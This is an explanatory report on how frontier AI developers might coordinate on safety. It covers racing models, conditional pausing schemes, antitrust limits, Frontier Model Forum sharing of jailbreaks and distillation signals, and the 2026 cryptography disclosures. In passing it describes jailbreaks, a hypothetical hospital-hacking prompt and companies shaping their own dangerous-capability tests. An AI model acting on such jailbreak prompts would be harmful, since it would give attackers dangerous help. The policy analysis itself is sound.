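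In this model, more enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually does. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise it too. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. By the model's formulas, the risk is zero if neither team knows how capable either of them is, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. The risk is highest when each knows both because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Complete ignorance is always safest. But when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, it is safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own.

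This apparent argument against inspections depends on each team choosing only once. Nobody can respond to a breach, so information only reveals how close the race is. The result is different in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

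If that danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint from a level start is not. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not. Faster safety research favours pacing because firms that match its speed give up less growth. With one set of the economists' values, raising the speed of safety research from half to nine-tenths of the firms' top speed cuts the danger needed to sustain pacing by four-fifths.

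Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough, since otherwise a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. They suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the delay. Together with the 2013 result, this suggests that inspectors should tell rivals promptly whether a company has kept to its limit, but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to overtaking them.

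Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which raises a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow. The other four change the payoffs in the table: larger shared gains raise the 3, protection for a company that slows alone raises the 0, a smaller advantage from cheating lowers the 5, and heavier losses from a general race lower the 1. Reducing the 5 to 4, for example, halves the expected penalty an agreement needs and lowers the weight companies must place on the next round from one half to one third.

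Their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for the companies.

Heavier shared losses don't always give companies more reason to keep an agreement, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that would hurt every player. The shared loss cancels out when each player compares its options, so its choice depends on its fear of coming second. A shared danger gives a company reason to hold back only if the company believes that holding back makes the disaster less likely.

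In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled developers who could choose to join a binding agreement to act safely. Either their peers or an institution punished those who joined and then broke it. This produced good results for society across the short races they considered, whereas punishing all risky development sometimes suppressed useful innovation. Because developers were punished for breaking the agreement, the result offers little support for pledges without sanctions.

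There is also some evidence from people playing such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, by Domingos and Han, in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to the risk of a later setback. The experiment's result is a reason to watch a signatory that has fallen behind, though executives with shareholders may not act like players in a stylised game.

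### Free-riding among several companies

When more than two companies are involved, each is more tempted to free-ride (to benefit from the others' restraint or effort without contributing). If three developers slow down, a fourth that keeps going gets a safer world and a chance to take the lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for this, using a model of three companies. A catastrophe would wipe out all three companies' stakes, but each considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the three companies' research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

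If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common limit would bring. In a version of the scenario with a smaller prize for winning, however, the rivals might speed up instead. The figures describe one pessimistic scenario and are not a forecast.

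### Promises that depend on other companies

A company can protect itself from free-riders by promising to slow only if its rivals verifiably do the same. Suppose A and B both make this promise, and each can immediately see what the other does. If A races, B will race too, so A will get 1 rather than 5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both slowed. The promises remove both the reward for cheating and the risk of slowing alone. They may therefore appeal to a company like Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

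The protection depends on the quality of the verification. If B takes three months to discover that A has sped up, A can still gain a lead of up to three months. To avoid waiting for each other, the companies could agree on a starting date. Alternatively, they could slow for just two weeks at first, to limit what an honest company can lose, and continue only if an inspector confirms that both slowed.

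The wording of the condition also matters. If a company promises to slow down only if "all developers" do, any one developer can keep the promise from taking effect by refusing. The condition is much easier to meet if it names only the four or five rivals able to overtake the company.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a conditional promise in detail. Under its five-step scheme, developers would pause whenever any developer's model proved sufficiently dangerous in tests.

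In the first step, developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop biological weapons. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing a test, which is hard to define because a low threshold would cause frequent, expensive pauses and a high one could miss a real danger. A company that runs its own tests may also, intentionally or not, run them in a way that keeps its models below the threshold.

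In step two, a developer stops training any model that fails. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research. This step depends on others being able to detect the failure, since the developer may be the only one that knows about it and could lose its lead by admitting it. A whistleblower programme would make discovery more likely, as would an auditor with the right to read documents and interview staff.

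In step three, the other developers must also pause work on "similar" models once they learn of the failure from the first developer, a public notice or a third party. The scheme does not define similarity, so a rival could argue that its own model has a different design or different training data. A company also cannot withdraw a model that it has already released for anyone to download. If developers used different auditors, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

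In step four, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. If existing techniques aren't good enough, the pause has no obvious end, and the burden of staying in the agreement grows each week.

Work resumes in step five, when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that caused the pause. The other developers will probably want to restart before the one whose model failed. If each company decides for itself, the least patient one determines when everyone restarts. They could vote instead, but that may cause problems under competition law.

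Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, one auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement. They find the shared auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. The weakness of a contract is that a company can pay the fine and carry on, as one would expect it to whenever *pF* is too small.

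None of the private versions binds a developer that refuses to join, and Alaga and Schuett accept that a single non-participant might be enough to cause severe harm. An outsider also weakens the members' reasons to comply. If its progress reduces the value of slowing together from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected penalty must be at least 3 instead of 2, and the weight members place on the next round must be at least three quarters instead of one half.

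Developers in other countries are the hardest to include. A national law may not reach them, and Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate easily. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down. How much this matters for a pause depends on how far behind the other developers are and how long the pause lasts. A developer that is a year behind is unlikely to overtake anybody during a six-week pause, though it will get closer. A year-long pause is much harder to sustain unless that developer takes part.

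### What to look for in a real agreement

An agreement is more likely to last if it requires actions that outsiders can observe, assigns someone to check compliance, gives companies something to lose by breaking it, and covers the companies that could overtake the rest. The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence meets some of these conditions better than others.

Outsiders can observe only some of the actions. They could find out whether a company has appointed an external auditor much more easily than whether its internal controls work. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from racing. In Gan's model, if the accord led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent.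 It would fall to 4 per cent if a common limit on research were added.

The accord provides for an auditor but does not require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals cannot rely on them to confirm that everyone is complying. It also sets no penalties, so for now *F* is whatever harm a breach would do to a company's reputation or its relations with the White House.

The White House accord has good coverage within the United States. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia among the signatories. None of the signatories is a Chinese developer. To turn the accord into an agreement on pace, the signatories would need to add a limit that an auditor can measure, such as a cap on the share of its computing power that each company may use to make its models more capable. They would also have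 to let the auditors tell the other signatories about a breach, and agree in advance on the consequences.

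## Checking what competition law allows

Adding a measurable limit, auditors who report breaches to the other signatories, and agreed consequences would turn the White House accord into an agreement on pace. It would also make the accord harder to defend in court, because all three are good evidence that competitors have promised one another to hold back their products. Competition law (usually called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such promises.

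### Why agreements between rivals are risky

Competition is supposed to give customers lower prices, better products and more choice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, outlaws "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary business contracts, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which means they look at an agreement's purpose and effects and weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. A court would weigh the effects of two bakeries sharing a laboratory for testing flour, but it would condemn an agreement between them to bake fewer loaves, even if they argued that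 people eat too much bread.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, however, and Felstead points out that a developer that truly decides alone to pause is unlikely to break it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model therefore carries little risk if Anthropic made it independently. The delay would be much riskier if Anthropic had promised it to OpenAI in return for a similar delay.

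The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, so a company that has the current government's approval may still end up in court. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and those who win can usually recover three times their losses.

Rivals can also face legal action for exchanging information, because knowing one another's plans makes it easier to stop competing without a formal deal. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which ran an information exchange for meat producers. The government alleged that the company's data had helped producers raise prices and reduce output. For AI companies, sensitive information would include prices, customers and planned release dates.

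Courts are generally more tolerant of private standard-setting because common standards can make products safer and easier to compare. But courts still look at how members use the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to grant them antitrust immunity.

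### From a shared warning to a speed limit

The risk is usually lowest when companies exchange technical knowledge and highest when they agree to produce less.

Under competition law, sharing the details of an attack is the safest form of collaboration. A statutory exemption from 2015 already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The law is less clear about distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies can reduce their legal risk by sharing only technical signs of an attack, such as suspicious network addresses, and keeping them away from sales staff. Sharing customer lists adds risk, as does agreeing to refuse a particular customer, which may amount to a boycott.

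A joint safety test also carries fairly little legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but could show each company what its rival is about to launch and when. An independent tester who passes on only the safety findings would reduce that problem. The legal risk rises sharply if both companies must hold back their models when one model fails.

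A common testing standard is relatively easy to defend under competition law if it is published, any developer can help write it, and each company decides what to do about its own results. It is harder to defend if the largest companies choose tests that smaller rivals cannot afford, or agree not to sell any product that fails.

An agreement to delay a model is much riskier, though how risky depends on its design. Felstead compares the four ways of running the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Pausing under public pressure alone raises little concern, and pausing because a law requires it raises none. A contract between developers could be illegal per se. A shared auditor is easier to defend, especially if it applies objective tests, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A court would probably also view a delay more favorably if it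 addressed a specific danger and had a fixed end.

An agreement to limit the rate of progress, such as a shared cap on the computing power used to make models more capable, would probably be the hardest to defend. It could apply even when no model had failed a test, it might have no end date, and it would restrict what frontier developers compete on.

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. According to a 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute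 "complementary skills, assets or activities". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An AI pause would have a better purpose than the exhaust agreement, but it too would limit technical development.

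### Whether frontier developers may lawfully agree to pause

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In an article for the legal website Lawfare, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) replied that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it.

Felstead argues that a pause has to be collective to achieve much, but rivals that jointly promise to stop work on new models are agreeing to supply less. If a court treated their promise as a restriction on output, it would be illegal per se, and the judge would never consider safety. Making the agreement vaguer would not solve this, because a pause would depend on firm commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties, and a plaintiff would use these same terms to prove that an agreement existed.

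Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad for the public.

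Felstead also gives the best argument on the other side, that frontier AI may be different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people who would suffer it are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that begins after a failed test and is monitored by outsiders. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the engineers could have made a similar argument. The main difference is the scale of the harm.

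Companies might do better to contest the per se label first. Felstead's longer paper notes that courts sometimes do not apply it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist. A sports league, for example, cannot sell matches unless the teams agree on the rules. No court has much experience with AI pauses. A developer could also argue that some models cannot be sold safely until everyone agrees on safeguards, though this would be easier to argue for a short delay than for a general slowdown.

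Felstead doubts that the companies would want to find out. Whatever the eventual ruling, they would face years of litigation and possibly triple damages.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, within a week of that month's calls for collaboration, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

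Their main evidence is public. They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They object to private agreement between the companies, not to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

On this evidence the case looks difficult to win. A company can praise a rival's essay the same day without promising to do what it proposes, and courts have held that companies do not break section 1 merely by following one another's lead. Anthropic and OpenAI also released models soon after the calls, which makes it harder to show that subscribers lost anything. Private messages setting out who would slow down, and by how much, would make the claim far stronger. No ruling in the case seems to have been reported by early December.

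Even a weak lawsuit can give each company a reason to describe any later delay as its own decision and to avoid the specific mutual promises that would make a pause verifiable.

### Amodei, Altman and the waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his September essay. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, the government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

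Altman and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, because they were largely talking about different activities. A company like OpenAI can start on Altman's list today, because it can write safety cases and admit embedded evaluators without any rival's consent. Amodei also wanted developers to agree on common standards and limits to progress. Those agreements are much closer to what section 1 forbids, so a company may need legal help with them.

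The government was suspicious of the request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity in seeking more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would allow considerably more than a waiver for conversations, so it helps to ask which of the two a company wants when it says it needs relief from antitrust law.

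Lawyers with no obvious stake in the slowdown were also unenthusiastic about an exemption. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. The panel includes former senior officials from both enforcement agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted seven anonymous answers:

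| Position | Answers quoted |
|---|---|
| No exemption; existing law is enough | 2 |
| No exemption, but guidance would help | 3 |
| Guidance is needed, but not an exemption | 1 |
| An exemption or guidance is needed | 1 |

These seven quotations fit the Chamber's summary that most respondents opposed a formal exemption and saw value in guidance, though they are not a vote count. The experts gave different reasons. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. The expert who considered guidance necessary cited the *Professional Engineers* case and warned that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.

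### What each remedy would cover

| Remedy | What it could protect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Any collaboration that the agencies choose to address | Does not stop private or state lawsuits |
| Business review letter | One proposal that companies describe to the Justice Department in advance | Often takes months, and does not stop private lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and standard-setting | Excludes restrictions on output |
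| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanges about cyber threats and defences | Does not cover most other AI dangers |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing information about listed AI risks, and coordinated delays | Companies must prove their purpose |
| A law requiring a pause | Any delay that the law requires | No such law exists |

Guidance could come soonest, but in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. These had included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm, such as those whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. A group containing most of the frontier developers would probably have exceeded that limit. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once in a Generation Opportunity*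 (2026). CEI, a free-market research group, responded by requesting guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

The research act gives joint ventures useful protection. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But the act depends on a formal contract, which suits a planned programme of tests better than an urgent call between engineers. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend the act to allow output restrictions that reduce a demonstrable risk, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

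Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a broader exemption in July 2026 with the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would cover six types of risk, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself dangerously. Companies could share information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

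The bill's exemption would therefore cover even the riskiest forms of collaboration, including some agreements on pace, but with substantial safeguards. A company relying on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial, which might be difficult if the delay also gave it time to catch up with a rival. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer overtake the rest.

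The bill is weaker on openness. Companies would have to notify the government but would not need its approval, and the Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public. Customers and outside researchers might never learn that a pause existed, what caused it or whether the companies kept to it.

### Whether the law is an obstacle or an excuse

The clearest evidence that fear of antitrust law prevents safety work concerns distillation. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes the testimony, argues that a joint response is necessary because each company sees only part of an attack. Meserole speaks for companies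 that would benefit from an exemption, but his statement is specific and on the record.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share threat information with competitors because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. According to Just Security, enough doubt remained that Congress passed the statutory exemption 20 months later.

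Other evidence is weaker. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have restricted their 2025 test to public models because they feared regulators, but they could equally have wanted to protect trade secrets. The International Center for Law & Economics then cited Felstead's article to the agencies to illustrate the problem, so a guess about two companies' motives is now being cited as evidence. A Just Security article also reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers in off-the-record discussions. That article was written by people who work on the issue at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill and supports it.

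None of this shows that the law forbids most safety work. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident sharing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room than the waiver debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's members have signed an information-sharing agreement. Fear of the law may well have narrowed these efforts, but rivalry could have done the same, as Just Security partly concedes.

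A company can use antitrust law as an excuse, especially for not doing things it could do alone. It does not need a competitor's agreement to publish its test results, admit outside evaluators, report an incident to the government or delay its own model. If the work does require an agreement, a reader can ask whether the company has requested a business review letter from the Justice Department for a specific proposal. The process is slow, but a company that has cited the law as an obstacle for a year has had time to try it.

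One supporter of the Schiff–Banks bill, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026) that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they could coordinate without legal risk. If Congress passed the bill and the companies still shared little, rivalry would become a more likely explanation than legal risk.

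## Judging shared information and pooled research

Competition law already allows companies to share most technical warnings and jointly fund most safety research. They have done some of both for years, but the record is hard to judge because an organisation can publish reports for a decade without outsiders knowing whether a developer ever acted on one.

One way to judge a collaboration is to ask what went in (money, staff and data), what came out (alerts, papers and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models), and who acted differently because of it. Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to break into a hospital's network, and warns five rivals. The engineers' time and the prompt went in, and the warning came out. If one rival tries the prompt, finds its chatbot also answers, and blocks the prompt that week, the warning changed what that rival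 did. If all five had blocked the prompt a month earlier, the warning was accurate but useless.

Organisations mostly report their spending and publications because those are easy to count. A changed decision is harder to document, and it is still only a step towards a safety outcome.

### How the Frontier Model Forum passes on warnings

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum now has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

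The agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving an answer it should refuse. "Threats" are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and the category includes clues about who is responsible. "Capabilities of concern" are dangerous things a model can do, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

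The information is meant to pass between specialists. In early trials based on members' publications, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other companies. Under the agreement, a member that discovers a jailbreak decides whether to share it. If it does, the Forum provides a confidential channel to the other members, whose teams working on that problem can then test and repair their own models.

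The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lets recipients use shared information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. A company that hears about a rival's new capability should therefore not use the warning to improve its own products. This limit is hard to enforce because one permitted purpose is generating training data to fix safety gaps, and outsiders cannot see what else the data improves.

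The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 was the first public account of results. The Forum said that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information had "supported" their efforts to make models safer. It had also used the information to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May the Forum was making a stronger claim, that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

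This claim that companies changed what they did is plausible. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a member has good reason to test a rival's list. But the Forum gave no example of an improvement. It also did not say how many reports members had exchanged, how many each had sent, how long warnings took to arrive, or whether any member had withheld a serious discovery. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether sharing is widespread or two companies send nearly all the reports.

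The Forum could publish much of this without helping attackers. It could release yearly totals for each category and the number of members that changed a safeguard after a warning, since neither would reveal an unfixed weakness. It could also describe one old case in full, once every member had repaired the flaw.

Coverage is also limited, since neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. These criteria make members more willing to trust one another, but they can exclude the careless developers who most need the warnings. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

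The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Its *Publications* list shows 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. That is a respectable output for the money, but it doesn't show whether the member companies followed the advice.

### Whether members of sharing schemes actually share

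Cybersecurity has a longer record. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres, which collect reports of attacks from members and send out warnings. Banks founded one of the first in 1999. The centres have lasted, which suggests members find them worth paying for, but most do not publish who contributes.

In 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets organisations' computers automatically exchange signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses. Two years later the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, although well over a hundred had signed up. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because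 one important federal agency had stopped taking part.

The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn explained in 2003 that sharing information can let companies reach the same level of security for less money. But sending a report takes time and may reveal an embarrassing failure, so without some further incentive, companies will use others' reports without sending their own.

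The Forum may do better because it is small. Six companies can easily notice if one of them never contributes, and their specialists are likely to meet again. A few detailed reports may also be worth more than millions of internet addresses. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director, asked policymakers to favour meaningful information over volume. A low count of reports would therefore not prove that the Forum had failed. It would be more worrying if most of the useful reports came from one member, because the exchange would then depend on that company's goodwill.

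Meserole also wanted clearer rules on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether the public could later obtain information that companies had volunteered to government. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a legal duty to report. Experience in aviation offers some support for protecting people who volunteer near misses. But the same protection could let an AI company discuss a serious failure with its rivals without telling the regulator. A reasonable compromise would protect early warnings and still require companies to report incidents that meet a published threshold.

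### Signs of model copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share signs of adversarial distillation, which means copying a model by distillation in breach of its owner's terms. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter.

The safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* says a copied model may keep strong coding skills but little of the safety training, making it more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Meserole adds that if the copier releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it without getting past the original company's defences.

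The companies also have a commercial reason to collaborate. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the three companies as protecting their "commercial edge" while cheaper Chinese models eroded their pricing power. A company that has spent billions on a model would want to stop rivals from copying it cheaply even if the copies were safe.

Common attitudes to distillation also depend on commercial intent. Toner (2026) told the Senate that people largely see some research uses of distillation as legitimate, provided that the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. That standard might allow distillation by a careless academic who removed safeguards, but would rule it out for a careful competitor that kept them all.

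The sharing probably serves both safety and commercial motives. The commercial motive helps because companies that lose money to copying have a strong incentive to keep sending reports, which the government's cybersecurity scheme lacked. But it also affects which cases they look for. If safety is a serious aim, one would expect the companies to warn one another about anyone who strips out safeguards, whether or not that person sells a competing product. They would also test the copies for dangerous abilities and tell the people those abilities threaten.

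Shared alerts are also likely to include mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum says that adversarial distillation is difficult to detect because each common method also has harmless uses. For example, a researcher who asks a model to explain thousands of its answers may be studying its reasoning or copying it. If three companies act on the same mistaken alert, that researcher could lose access to most of the leading models at once. Anyone who loses an account this way should be able to appeal to a person who can correct the shared record.

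No public evidence yet shows that the alerts have reduced copying. Meserole said members had been conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, which suggests that the exchange was limited. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and that government should act as well. The companies could test whether the sharing works by comparing how long copying campaigns lasted, and how many outputs each campaign collected, before and after the companies began to warn one another.

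### Cooperation over dangerous findings

Information can sometimes be dangerous in itself. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations will have to switch to other encryption methods. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

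The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks. They gave no date for publishing the rest.

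In this case, it is unusually clear who changed what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their plans to adopt post-quantum encryption in their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. After the companies' disclosures, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government systems and breaks foreign codes, called for an immediate transition in national security systems. Eight technology companies also urged everyone else to hurry, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). By July 2027, it should be possible to ask the two companies whether they met their deadline.

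It is less clear how much of this came from collaboration between the companies. Each found weaknesses by itself and could have reported them alone. Their visible joint work was on the announcement, which did need some coordination. On 2 December the NSA had called for urgent action, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts had struggled to judge the danger, and that the statements on 5 December were meant to avoid more confusion.

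*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times story that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The joint statement did not mention a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI. Outsiders therefore cannot establish what the agency asked for or what the companies promised.

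Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and thought companies should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, but she objected to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

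Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement. The argument suits them because they would rather continue, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but these interests don't make her argument wrong.

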